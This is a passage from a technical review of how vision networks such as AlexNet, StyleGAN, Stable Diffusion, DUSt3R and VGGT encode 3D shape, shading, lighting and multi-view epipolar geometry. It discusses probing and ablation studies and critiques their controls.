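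The experiment started with 80 random solid shapes made of smoothly joined limbs. While a monkey looked at a fixed point, the shapes flashed one at a time in the part of the visual field that the recorded neuron responded to. A program then altered the shapes that produced the strongest responses, and repeated this over several generations. It also showed some of the best shapes in four versions with the same outline: matte, polished, flat and bright, and flat and dark.

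The measure of solid preference was

(R_s − R_f) / max(R_s, R_f),

where R_s is the total response to the solid versions and R_f the total response to the flat ones, using whichever solid and flat style the neuron responded to more. A neuron with totals of 20 and 10 scores 0.5, and one that responds only to flat shapes scores −1. Of 143 neurons, 94 scored above zero, or 66 per cent, though the paper's summary says that roughly half preferred solid shapes.

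Three further tests looked at whether the neurons were responding to something simpler than shape:

- Across a wide range of contrasts, 11 solid-preferring neurons still had an average score of 0.26, down from 0.46.
- Another 11 saw random-dot stereograms, in which only the difference between the two eyes' views reveals the shape. Their average was 0.21, down from 0.37.
- For 25 neurons, the researchers rendered shapes in chrome and glass, which have no ordinary shading. In 20 of them, shapes that had originally produced strong responses still did better on average than shapes that had produced weak ones.

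Srinath and colleagues ran the same search on the third layer of AlexNet. Its 376 usable units had an average score of 0.15, and the spread of scores looked much like that in V4. Pospisil and colleagues had found units selective for the curvature of flat outlines in the same network, so it seems to contain both kinds of unit.

The evidence for solid shape coding is weaker in AlexNet than in the monkeys, because the three further tests were done only on the monkeys. AlexNet takes a single image, so the stereogram test can't be applied to it. The flat shapes were evenly filled, so any unit that responds to gradual changes in brightness would score above zero, even if it contributes nothing to the perception of shape. The search also selected shapes that drew strong responses when solid, which could favour the solid versions. Srinath and colleagues checked for this in monkeys by using a fixed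 set of shapes and got similar results. It would help to test AlexNet with chrome and glass shapes, and to run the original test on a copy with random weights.

Neither result shows a separation of shape from light, because the light in the recordings always came from the viewer's direction. With that lighting, the shortcut "brighter means facing the viewer" works. *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey* (Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard, 2009) varied the light, using eight shapes lit from four directions. V4 neurons were selective for both the shape and the direction of the light, with no single preferred direction. A solid-shape neuron may therefore also change its response when the light moves, and the same could be true of AlexNet's units.

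### A sphere's shading inside a cube's outline

When shading and outline conflict, a network's output can show which one it relies on. In *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes*, Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman (2016) ran this test on a convolutional network they had trained to recognise 12 properties of sculptures, such as flat surfaces, holes and thin parts. Their dataset had 143,000 photographs of works by 242 artists. They tested the network on artists whose work was not in the training data, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising an artist's style.

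For the conflict test, they rendered shapes that satisfy

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ + |z|ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2 the shape is a sphere, and as p increases it gradually turns into a cube. They then combined the shading of one shape with the outline of another and recorded how strongly the network predicted flat surfaces, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changes from sphere to cube | What stays fixed | Range of the prediction |
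|---|---|---|
| Shading and outline | nothing | 0.85 |
| Shading | outline of a sphere | 0.71 |
| Shading | outline of a cube | 0.73 |
| Outline | shading of a sphere | 0.15 |
| Outline | shading of a cube | 0.14 |

Shading clearly dominated, which fits Baker and colleagues' finding that classifiers made little use of whole outlines. But the question favoured shading, because flat faces lie inside the outline. The "shading" of a cube also includes the sharp, straight edges where its faces meet, and the network may have relied on those edges more than on gradual changes in brightness. Outlines would probably matter more for a property such as thinness. Fouhey and colleagues also suspect that the outline was hard to locate against some of the backgrounds.

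The same study gives some evidence that the network's prediction of shape depends little on the light. Under 100 random arrangements of one to six coloured lights, the prediction for a given sphere, cube or octahedron had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08, compared with a difference of 0.7 between a typical sphere and a typical cube. Surface material had a larger effect. A marble-like pattern changed the prediction for every shape, presumably because few marble statues have flat surfaces. We can't tell from these outputs whether the network estimates the light and corrects for it or relies on features that the light hardly affects, such as creases.

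Shading depends on which way a surface faces, not on how far away it is, so a network could use it to estimate normals without first working out depth. Fouhey and colleagues point to an earlier system that used identical architectures to predict depth and normals from a photograph. The normals it predicted directly had an average error of 20.9 degrees, compared with 30.3 degrees for normals computed from its depth maps.

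### Intrinsic images from StyleGAN

Unlike a classifier, an image generator starts from a code or random noise and produces a picture, much as a graphics program does. It therefore doesn't have to solve the inverse problem of recovering shape, surface colour and light from an image. It might still compute the three separately and then combine them, since that could be an efficient way to make realistic pictures.

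StyleGAN is a generator that learns by competing with a second network, which tries to tell its pictures from photographs. It turns a code w into a picture G(w). Bhattad and colleagues found that they could obtain an intrinsic image of the same scene by adding a fixed offset to the code:

G(w + d).

One offset d makes StyleGAN output surface normals, and others make it output depth, albedo or shading, without changing the network's weights. Each offset works for every scene. To find one, the researchers generated about 2,000 scenes, used other networks to estimate the desired property, and adjusted d until StyleGAN's output matched the estimates. About 200 scenes were often enough.

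The researchers also scored the results against these estimates, because the generated bedrooms have no real depth to measure. StyleGAN's depth maps had an average error of 0.102 relative to those of ZoeDepth, a depth estimator, while the best of the other depth networks had 0.124. But the researchers had fitted the offset to ZoeDepth's maps, which gave StyleGAN an advantage. StyleGAN's normals had an error of 0.083, compared with about 0.050 for the other networks.

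Multiplying an albedo map by its shading map should give the original picture. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the two offsets separately, yet in their examples the product of the two maps nearly matched the picture, and the match was closer than for maps from the method that had guided the search. This is good evidence that the maps are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that they separate albedo from shading correctly. An albedo map identical to the picture and a shading map equal to 1 everywhere would also give the picture when multiplied.

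To check whether StyleGAN can be made to produce almost any transformation of its pictures, Bhattad and colleagues looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves, and found none. This is a weak control because swapping halves moves everything, while a depth map leaves everything in place. A better control would be a meaningless map that stays aligned with the picture, such as depth multiplied by redness. If an offset could produce that map just as easily, the success with depth would mean much less.

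The evidence about light is more direct. StyLitGAN, a related method, adds an offset that changes the lighting of a generated scene without changing the scene itself. This is a causal intervention on the finished picture. When Bhattad and colleagues combined these offsets with their own, StyleGAN's normals varied less with the lighting than those of standard predictors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the predictors because they have only the pixels, while StyleGAN starts from the code for the scene.

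It is also unclear whether StyleGAN computes these maps when it makes an ordinary picture. Adding the offset puts the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and it may compute the maps only in that state.

### How much an added adapter learns for itself

Other generators have no known offsets of this kind, so Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, added a small trainable part. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps a layer's weights W fixed and adds a correction to its output:

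o = Wa + UVa,

where a is the layer's input and U and V are thin matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the correction has rank 8, then U and V together have 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in W. For Stable Diffusion, rank-8 adapters amounted to 0.17 per cent of the model's size. A separate set of adapters for each property made the generator output normals, depth, albedo or shading in place of a picture. This worked for most of the generators they tested, but not for a version of StyleGAN trained on ImageNet, whose ordinary pictures were also poor.

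The adapters are small, but they change the computation inside the network, so they could be learning to estimate normals instead of reading out normals that are already there. Du and colleagues attached the same adapters to a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights and got poor results, which shows that the original training matters. But the trained network also has good detectors for edges, textures and objects, which the random one lacks, and the adapters could be estimating normals from those.

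Their comparison with other methods is more informative. It gives the average error, in degrees, of the predicted normals for different numbers of labelled training images.

| Method | 250 images | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Adapters | 27.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 34.4 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 27.4 |

The adapters beat the linear probe by only 1.4 degrees with 250 images but by 8.2 degrees with 4,000, while the probe hardly improved. Most of the adapters' advantage therefore came from the extra labels. Du and colleagues take the gap to mean that information about normals is spread over many layers, and the adapters may need examples to find it. But the adapters may equally be learning to compute normals from other features. Even 250 images contain a lot of data, since each supplies a target at every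 pixel. Training the same adapters on a meaningless but aligned map would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence is weaker still for albedo and shading. Du and colleagues report that better generators give better intrinsic images. Across three face generators, in order of increasing picture quality, the error in normals fell from 20.0 to 16.9 to 15.3 degrees, but the error in shading rose slightly, from 0.0106 to 0.0110 to 0.0125. The albedo and shading targets also came from another program, so a low error only means that the adapters reproduced that program's way of splitting a picture. The tests against real measurements covered only normals and depth.

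Du and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how generators use this information when they make pictures. Chen and colleagues partly answered this question for depth by intervening on Stable Diffusion. A similar experiment for albedo would be to change the decoded albedo of a wall partway through generation and check whether the wall's colour changes in the finished picture while its shadows stay the same.

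### The light on a generated sphere

If a generator represents the light in a scene, it should be able to light a new object correctly. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard et al., 2026) tested 16 generators by having them add matte grey spheres to photographs of rooms. The photographs came from a dataset of about 1,000 rooms, each containing a real grey sphere and photographed repeatedly with a flash pointing in different directions. The researchers covered the real sphere with a plain grey disc, had the generator paint a new sphere, and worked out the direction of the light from the new sphere's shading.

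The median error ranged from 11.4 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.8 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The models were released over four years, and newer ones were no more accurate. FLUX.1 Fill, released in November 2024, had a lower error than three models from the later FLUX.2 family. Size didn't help either, since the FLUX.2 models with 4, 9 and 32 billion parameters had errors of 16.7, 15.7 and 15.8 degrees. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers may be training models to make attractive pictures rather than accurate ones, and that people wouldn't notice most of these errors.

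Most of the generators captured how the direction of the light varied across the room. Each picture had two spheres in different places, so the light reached them from slightly different directions. For 12 of the 16 generators, the median error in the angle between those directions was 5 degrees or less.

Errors were much larger for unusual lighting. Without the three worst models, the typical error was about 12 degrees for light from the front or above, about 20 to 23 degrees for light from either side, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. The generators also tended to place the light too close to the front. In the median model, a sphere that appeared to be lit from 30 degrees to one side corresponded to a real light at about 54 degrees.

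The generators did badly at separating light from albedo. When Giroux and colleagues specified the sphere's albedo in the prompt, its brightness hardly changed. A generator that represented light and albedo separately should have made a dark sphere look darker than a pale one under the same lamp. The problem could be how the models process the prompt, so a fairer test might be to give them a picture of the material instead of a description.

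### Bumps, dents and the assumed light

Assuming frontal light would not help a network tell bumps from dents. When the light comes from the camera's direction, brightness depends on how far a surface tilts but not on which way, so a bump and a dent of the same shape look identical. A preference for light from above would help, but *Shedding Light* doesn't establish that the generators have one. In one of its analyses the generators placed the light too low, and in another they placed it too high.

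When a picture fits two readings, most models still settle on one, as the larger models that Han and colleagues tested mostly did. Barron and Malik's program and Derender3D, a neural network that estimates shape and light together, always do, because they produce only one shape for each picture.

A network's interpretation of one shaded image doesn't reveal which assumption led to it. Suppose a network represents a round feature, bright at the top and dark at the bottom, as a bump. It may be assuming that light comes from above, or that objects are usually convex. Turning the image upside down distinguishes these assumptions. A network that assumes light from above should now represent the feature as a dent, while one that assumes convexity should still represent it as a bump.

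Training can also remove the preference for a light direction. Han and colleagues trained their own small model on objects lit from random directions, with no rule about where light usually comes from. The light direction that is consistent across its patches can therefore differ between runs.

### Faulty shadows and vanishing points

Perspective and shadows follow exact rules, so errors in them are easier to define than errors in albedo. Take a straight line through the point (X, Y, Z) that runs in the direction (a, b, c). A point at distance t along it appears in the image at

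x = f(X + ta) / (Z + tc).

As t grows, the horizontal position approaches fa/c and the vertical position approaches fb/c. These limits do not depend on the starting point, so the images of all lines with the same direction in space converge on the same *vanishing point*. With a focal length of 500 pixels, for example, every edge in the direction (1, 0, 2) has its vanishing point 250 pixels to the right of the centre.

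Shadows in sunlight follow the same rule because the sun's rays are nearly parallel. If you draw a line on a photograph from the top of each lamp post to the tip of its shadow, all the lines should meet at one point.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, used these regularities to detect generated pictures. They trained three classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight line segments, and the third only an estimate of the direction of perspective at each point. To make the test harder, the researchers concentrated on pictures that an ordinary pixel-based detector could not classify.

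Each classifier's score is how often it rated a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, where 50 per cent is chance. Scores ranged from 72 to 97 per cent. On indoor pictures where the pixel-based detector scored 51 per cent, the line classifier scored 82 per cent. The generated pictures used for training came from Kandinsky 3, but the classifiers also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. They failed on DeepFloyd unless retrained on its pictures.

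Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators can't reliably reproduce the geometry of real scenes. The classifiers' success alone doesn't prove this, because a generator that used certain camera angles too often would produce an unusual pattern of lines without breaking the rules of perspective. They reduced this problem by matching the captions of real and generated pictures. They also highlighted the regions that influenced the classifiers, which in their examples included badly aligned walls and shadows that pointed in different directions. Directly measuring how far the lines miss a common vanishing point would be more convincing.

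Newer generators still make such errors, but how often is unclear. *ControlVP* (2025) describes inconsistent vanishing points as a prominent problem in models such as Stable Diffusion, especially in pictures of buildings, and corrects them by giving the generator the buildings' outlines as a guide. *ImagenWorld* (2026) lists neglected shadows and reflections among the recurring mistakes of models that edit pictures. These results can't be compared with the 2023 scores, so they don't show whether perspective has improved.

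Models that answer questions about pictures also struggle to notice faulty shadows. In *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), models had to judge whether a shadow was physically consistent with its scene. The open models all scored within 3 percentage points of chance (50 per cent), and GPT-5 scored 54.1 per cent. Some models gave the same answer regardless of the picture.

A generator can contain fairly accurate maps of depth and normals and still get perspective wrong, because small local errors have large effects at a distance. Suppose the top and bottom edges of a wall are 200 pixels apart at one end of a picture and should meet 1,000 pixels away. If the bottom edge is level, the top one should slope at 11.3 degrees. An error of 2 degrees moves the meeting point to 845 pixels if the slope is too steep, or to 1,220 if it is too shallow. The normals that Du and colleagues recovered from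 Stable Diffusion had a median error of 12.5 degrees on real photographs. That is accurate enough for a convincing lamp or chair, but lines across a whole building have to agree much more closely.

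## Agreement between two or more views

When two photographs show the same scene from different positions, a point in one can appear only along a particular line in the other, whatever the scene contains. Networks such as DUSt3R and VGGT take two or more views at once and could use this rule, called the epipolar constraint, to work out where the cameras were. Nobody programmed the rule into them, so they are a good place to check whether networks learn a constraint that theory predicts.

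### The epipolar constraint

Suppose the spout of a kettle is visible in two photographs. Its position in the first photograph determines a ray on which the spout must lie. That ray appears as a straight line in the second photograph, called the *epipolar line*, and the requirement that the spout appear somewhere on this line is the *epipolar constraint*. A pair of image points that show the same scene point, such as the two images of the spout, is a *correspondence*.

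The algebra is short. Write an image point as x = (x, y, 1), in pixels from the centre of the picture, and let K be the matrix that turns the direction of a ray into an image point. For a pinhole camera, K = [f 0 0; 0 f 0; 0 0 1]. The direction of the ray through x is then K⁻¹x, and a scene point at depth Z on that ray is at ZK⁻¹x. Suppose that rotating by R and adding t converts positions in the first camera's coordinates into the second camera's. A point that appears in both views then satisfies

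Z₂K₂⁻¹x₂ = Z₁RK₁⁻¹x₁ + t.

Taking the cross product of t with both sides removes the last term, because t × t = 0. Taking the dot product with K₂⁻¹x₂ then removes the left side, because t × K₂⁻¹x₂ is perpendicular to K₂⁻¹x₂. Dividing by Z₁ leaves

(K₂⁻¹x₂) · (t × RK₁⁻¹x₁) = 0.

A cross product with t is the same as multiplication by a matrix, which textbooks write as [t]×. The constraint therefore becomes

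x₂ᵀFx₁ = 0, with F = K₂⁻ᵀEK₁⁻¹ and E = [t]×R.

F is the *fundamental matrix*. E, the *essential matrix*, contains only the rotation and movement between the cameras. The two inverses convert pixels back into ray directions. Both depths cancel, so we can check the constraint without knowing how far away anything is.

F also has to have rank 2. The three numbers in Fx₁ are the coefficients of the epipolar line in the second picture. Every ray from the first camera starts at its pinhole, so every epipolar line passes through the *epipole*, the point where that pinhole would appear in the second picture. The epipole is e = K₂t, and eᵀF = tᵀ[t]×RK₁⁻¹ = 0. Because e is nonzero, F can't have rank 3. If it had rank 3, its lines would not all meet at one point, and no pair of pinhole cameras could produce them.

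The simplest case is a pure sideways shift. Let the second camera be identical to the first and 10 cm to its right, so that R is the identity and t = (−0.1, 0, 0). Apart from an overall factor, which doesn't matter,

F = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 −1 0],

and x₂ᵀFx₁ = y₂ − y₁. The constraint is y₂ = y₁, so matching points lie on the same row. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point 0.4 m to the right, 0.2 m down and 2 m away appears at (100, 50) in the first picture and (75, 50) in the second. A point twice as far along the same ray also appears at (100, 50) in the first picture, but at (87.5, 50) in the second. The row stays the same and the column gives the depth. The singular values of F are 1, 1 and 0, as rank 2 requires, and the epipole is infinitely far to the side, which is why the epipolar lines are parallel.

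Some stereo networks have this rule built in. *BINO* (Zhou, 2026) gives each row of patches its own learned vector, because matches in its input pairs lie on the same row. We can't use a network with that design to test whether training alone would produce the rule. VGGT has no such component and must handle cameras that turn and move in any direction.

### What several views leave open

Doubling t doubles F and leaves the equation unchanged, so two views don't determine the size of the scene.

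If the cameras' calibration is also unknown, the ambiguity is much larger. Let P be the 3 by 4 matrix that projects a scene point X, written with a fourth coordinate of 1, into the image. For any invertible 4 by 4 matrix H,

PX = (PH⁻¹)(HX),

so changing every scene point by H and every camera by H⁻¹ gives the same pictures. H has 16 entries, of which one is an overall factor, which leaves 15 free numbers. Seven of them move, turn or resize the scene. The other eight distort it, and can turn a square room into a skewed one. To rule out the distortions, a system needs assumptions about cameras or scenes.

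VGGT learns such assumptions from data, and they don't always lead to consistent estimates. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) builds maps of buildings by running VGGT on overlapping batches of photographs. VGGT can estimate different camera calibrations for the same photograph in two batches, so the system forces the two estimates to match before joining the batches.

### The fundamental matrix in three networks

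Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked for the fundamental matrix F inside DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. They used rendered pairs of views of objects such as chairs and bags, and three sets of real photographs. For each layer, they trained a small two-layer probe to output the nine entries of F. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe read the camera tokens, the extra tokens from which the networks compute each camera's position. DUSt3R has no camera token, so the probe read the average of the features after each decoder block.

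The training loss for the probe was the squared *Sampson distance*, which measures how far a known correspondence is from obeying F:

(x₂ᵀFx₁)² / (a₂² + b₂² + a₁² + b₁²),

where a₂ and b₂ are the first two entries of Fx₁, and a₁ and b₁ are the first two of Fᵀx₂. In the sideways case, the bottom of the fraction is 2. A match that is 2 pixels off its row scores 4/2 = 2, and the square root is 1.4 pixels. That is the smallest correction that works, with each point moving 1 pixel towards the other's row.

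In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe's error dropped suddenly at about layers 12 to 14 and kept falling until the last layer. In DUSt3R, the error was already low in the early decoder blocks and rose slightly towards the end. A linear probe showed the same pattern with larger errors.

None of the three networks is trained to predict F. But VGGT's training targets include the cameras' positions, orientations and fields of view, which determine F, so it would be surprising if F were missing near the last layer. The sudden change in the middle layers is more informative.

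In the middle layers, the matrix decoded by the probe was also close to rank 2, although nothing in the probe's design forced it to be. Software that estimates the fundamental matrix F from matched points normally imposes this condition afterwards by setting the smallest singular value to zero. Bratulić and colleagues did not do this, so the smallest singular value shows how closely the decoded matrix obeys the constraint. It reached its minimum, about 0.00025 of the largest singular value, in the same layers where the error dropped. They consider a ratio below 0.001 acceptable.

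The test depends on the probe's accuracy, because the true F has rank 2 and any accurate estimate must be close to the true F. The ratio also depends on the units. The identity matrix has rank 3 and a ratio of 1. Rewriting it for coordinates 500 times larger gives diag(1/250,000, 1/250,000, 1), which still has rank 3 but a ratio of 0.000004. The fall in the ratio from layer to layer is therefore better evidence than its final value, although Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge that the trend across layers is not very clean.

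### Attention heads that match points

Classical software computes the fundamental matrix F from correspondences, which are pairs of matching points in two views. Each correspondence gives a linear equation in the nine entries of F, and only the ratios between entries matter, so eight correspondences are usually enough. If the networks do something similar, they should find correspondences before F becomes decodable.

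For each attention head, Bratulić and colleagues took every patch in one rendered view, found the patch in the other view that received the most attention from it, and counted how often this was the true match. In VGGT, many heads matched patches well between about layers 10 and 16, starting shortly before the probe's error dropped. Depth Anything 3 also matched best in its middle layers, in all three sizes they tested. DUSt3R's heads matched patches starting in the first decoder block, which fits the early appearance of F in that model.

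Other studies also suggest that VGGT matches views in its middle layers. In *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers*, Wang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that attention at layer 15 is concentrated on very few patch pairs, which tend to be correspondences. Skipping a single middle layer made the estimated camera positions much worse, while skipping early or late layers did little harm.

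In *RegimeVGGT*, You, Lyu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the keys in one layer at a time. A key is the part of a token that other tokens' queries are scored against, so shuffling keys scrambles which patches exchange information but not the information itself. Shuffling changed the camera output most at about layer 15 and the depth output most at about layer 14. The researchers also trained linear probes for depth, normals and point maps, and subtracted what a probe could predict from a patch's position, colour and edge strength alone. The remaining information built up mainly in layers 11 to 18.

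The late layers are harder to interpret. You et al. report that skipping cross-image attention in the last six layers leaves the shape of the scene intact but ruins the camera estimates, which seems to contradict Wang et al. The two studies used different scenes and may have skipped different combinations of layers. Maggio and Carlone found that layer 22 gives the clearest sign of whether two photographs overlap. Its attention picked out the right place even for a patch of plain white wall. It also correctly gave a low score to photographs of two similar office cubicles that a separate image-search network had matched with high confidence. A white patch looks like the rest of the wall, so by that layer the network must be using the patch's surroundings or its position in space.

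Many matches may need no geometry. *SAF3R* (2026) examines four reconstruction networks, including VGGT, and finds that the patches selected by the matching heads overlap heavily with those whose DINO features are most similar. VGGT starts from a DINO encoder, so it could inherit much of its matching ability. But appearance alone can't distinguish one chair leg from another. Bratulić and colleagues found that in VGGT's early layers, a chair leg often matched a different leg in the other view. After the matching heads, the features were better for finding the same physical point and worse for finding parts that were only similar.

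None of this shows that the network uses the epipolar constraint to choose between matches, as classical software does when it discards correspondences that don't fit F. A direct test would use a scene in which one patch has two identical candidate matches in the second view, one on its epipolar line and one off it. If attention moves to the candidate on the line after layer 14, where F is available, the network is using the constraint.

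### Disabling the matching heads

Bratulić and colleagues then set attention weights to zero in the heads that matched best, and computed F from the camera positions the network predicted. They measured the network's own output, which avoids the circularity of testing a probe's own direction.

In VGGT, disabling just four heads in one middle layer badly degraded the geometry. Larger interventions in the middle layers of VGGT and Depth Anything 3 produced errors so large that the estimate had in effect failed. Disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. DUSt3R was instead sensitive in its early layers, which is again where its matching heads are. Removing whole heads or all attention to the other image left 72 per cent of DUSt3R's runs without a valid camera position, so its reported errors cover only the remaining runs.

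The comparison with early and late layers doesn't rule out that the middle layers matter for other reasons. A middle-layer head that doesn't match points might be just as important, so disabling such heads would be a fairer control.

More local interventions partly address this. Bratulić and colleagues removed only the attention between each patch and its true match, or between the patch and a 5 by 5 block around the match. The geometry still got worse, though less than when they removed whole heads. When they removed only the attention to the exact match, the neighbouring patches still provided enough information for a partial recovery. They conclude that the matching heads cause the geometry to appear, but that these heads may also contribute in other ways.

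You et al. ablated patches instead of heads. They predicted the depth of each patch from its position, colour and edge strength, and selected the 10% of patches where this prediction was worst. These lay mostly along object outlines and jumps in depth. In scenes where depth varied a lot, ablating them changed VGGT's depth output 2.1 times as much as ablating random patches, and more than ablating the patches with the strongest brightness edges. In a nearly flat scene, the difference was smaller. VGGT's depth map therefore depends more on patches where depth changes than on patches where only brightness does. This could be because the network has a special representation of boundaries, or just because it can't fill in a missing patch at a boundary from its neighbours.

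### How DUSt3R brings two views together

DUSt3R's task is like moving the second view's points into place around the first view's. In *Understanding multi-view transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) followed this process by training a separate probe after each attention and feedforward layer of the decoder to predict the point map. Each probe processed one patch at a time, so it couldn't align the two views by itself.

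The first view's shape was already good at the encoder's output, before the network had compared the two pictures. With two overlapping views of a fire hydrant, the second view had the right rotation after one decoder block, and later blocks corrected its scale and position. The network needed several blocks to arrange two views of chairs from nearly opposite sides, and it never correctly arranged opposite views of a tree stump.

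Within each block, cross-attention brought in information from the other view and moved the patches visible in both views towards their matches. This distorted the second view, because patches visible only in that view stayed where they were. Self-attention within the second view then moved those patches to catch up with the others.

Stary and colleagues rigidly aligned each predicted point map with the true one and measured the remaining error, which reflects shape and not camera position. Over DUSt3R's whole decoder, the self-attention layers reduced this error by 94 per cent of its starting value, while the cross-attention layers increased it by 11 per cent and the feedforward layers by 7 per cent. The cross-attention and feedforward layers therefore repeatedly violate the constraint that a rigid scene keeps its shape, and the self-attention layers restore it.

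DUSt3R's matches improved over the same blocks. Five of the 12 cross-attention heads in the first block attended to possible matches. The best head in each block attended to within one patch of the true match about 40 per cent of the time at the start, and over 60 per cent after six blocks. In one example, early blocks confused a chair's two armrests, and later blocks told them apart. A classical program usually settles its correspondences before computing the geometry from them, whereas DUSt3R improves both together.

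Stary and colleagues also looked for one shared estimate of the camera's position. Four self-attention heads in the second block attended to the same few tokens regardless of the patch, which made those tokens a plausible place to store it. Blocking them left the decoded point map almost unchanged. They tested only one layer and one pair of pictures, so DUSt3R may still store the camera's position elsewhere or spread it over many tokens. Bratulić and colleagues could decode F from the average of the features, so the features do contain information about the cameras' relative position.

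The same study gives some evidence that DUSt3R's features do not encode absolute scale. Stary and colleagues compared the point-map probes, whose training ignores overall size, with probes trained on depth in metres, correcting the scale and offset of both before scoring. At the last block, 97.5 per cent of the depths from the point map were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, compared with 79.5 per cent from the probe trained on metres. They attribute the difference to the features' lack of absolute scale. This explanation is consistent with the geometry, since two views alone do not determine absolute scale, and DUSt3R's training loss ignores scale too.

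### Large changes of viewpoint

Networks trained on single pictures never have to match two views, but their features might still agree across views if they describe the surface itself. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training anything. For each patch in one photograph of an object, they found the patch with the most similar features in another photograph and checked whether both showed the same point on the object. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for different angles between the views, using whichever of four layers had the best average.

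| Network | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| SAM | 88.6 | 56.2 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

For nearby views, DINOv2, DeiT III and Stable Diffusion are almost equally accurate. At the largest angles between views, DINOv2 is right nearly three times as often as Stable Diffusion, which is hardly better than CLIP. Any method would get worse as the views move apart, because surfaces look different and fewer points are visible in both, but this doesn't explain why some networks drop so much faster than others.

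On chairs seen from very different angles, Stable Diffusion usually matched a leg to a leg and a seat corner to a seat corner, but often the wrong one. El Banani and colleagues think that its features combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, such as "chair leg, on the right". That combination stops identifying the correct leg when the camera moves to the other side of the chair, because the leg that was on the right now appears on the left. It can still succeed on standard tests of *semantic correspondence*, which involve matching the same part on two different animals or objects, because photographers tend to show them from similar angles.

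Good depth features don't imply features that stay the same across views. Across all the networks, scores for depth and normals correlated strongly with each other, but less strongly with scores for matching at large angles. This fits Marr's distinction between the viewer-centred 2.5D sketch and the object-centred 3D model. Features could also change with viewpoint in a regular way that a trained probe could undo but direct comparison would miss.

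In *Feat2GS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small probe for each scene to turn every pixel's features into a soft coloured blob in space. They then rendered the blobs from new viewpoints and compared the results with real photographs. On one set of objects with measured shapes, the average error in the blobs' positions across ten networks ranged from 5.4 for RADIO, which was trained to imitate several other networks, to 11.6 for Stable Diffusion. The error was 46.7 for features that held only pixel position and colour.

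CLIP, at 6.7, did better than DINOv2, at 8.6, which reverses their order in the matching test. Each probe was fitted to a single scene and started from a point cloud that DUSt3R had computed. DUSt3R supplied much of the geometry, and the features mainly had to distinguish one surface point from another, so the test is a weaker measure of whether a network's own features agree across views.

### Hidden patches and repeated objects

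The epipolar constraint limits where a match can lie, but it doesn't determine what to do when there is no match. To create such cases, Bratulić and colleagues used views of a rendered object from cameras 10 to 25 degrees apart and covered parts of one view with white squares, each three patches wide. They then counted how many of VGGT's 384 attention heads still linked a covered patch to the point it would have matched. About half of the heads that made this link before the patch was covered still did.

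VGGT was therefore filling in a hidden surface. Bratulić and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from DINOv2's training, which includes reconstructing the features of blanked-out patches. A simpler mechanism could also contribute. The viewpoint changes so little that the visible patches around the square nearly determine where the covered patch would be, if the surface continues smoothly behind the square.

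Either way, the network relies on an assumption that can be wrong. If the white square were a real card in front of the object, that part of the picture would show the card and should have no match. Covering a place where the object has an unexpected hole would show how much VGGT relies on such assumptions.

Covering patches hardly affected VGGT's camera estimates, while two programs that match local features and then solve for the fundamental matrix F did clearly worse. This doesn't show that the filled-in matches helped, because most of the object was still visible and a few good correspondences are enough to determine F.

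Repetition causes a different problem, in which every point has a match but some have several. If six identical bottles stand in a circle under even lighting, moving the camera 60 degrees round the circle gives exactly the same picture, so a second view from 20 degrees away is identical to one from 80 degrees away. No calculation on the two pictures can determine which angle is right. VGGT and both of the other programs inevitably failed on scenes of this kind. A wrong answer can still obey the epipolar constraint perfectly, because each possible camera position has its own consistent set of matches.

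When Bratulić and colleagues moved the lights so that the shadows broke the symmetry, the task became solvable. VGGT then did much better than the other programs, which couldn't find reliable matches among the identical objects. VGGT must have used the shadows or the shading, either directly or through the context they gave each patch.

Relying on appearance can also make VGGT less reliable when the two views are lit differently. The epipolar constraint doesn't involve light, so relighting one view leaves the correct F unchanged. VGGT handled most such changes, but it failed more often when one view was lit only from above or with strongly coloured light. It did well when both views had the same unusual lighting, so the failures come from a mismatch in appearance between the views, not from the unusual lighting itself.

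VGGT also worked consistently across focal lengths, while the older programs often failed. The exception to its advantage was close sideways stereo pairs, on which the older programs had a lower typical error than VGGT when they succeeded. Learned matching keeps working when matches are hard, though explicit geometry can be more precise on easy ones.

### Comparison with people

People also use several views to judge 3D shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compared more than 300 people with VGGT on finding the odd one out of three pictures. Two of the pictures show the same object from different angles, and the third shows a different object. The objects included chairs, tables and abstract shapes with no name.

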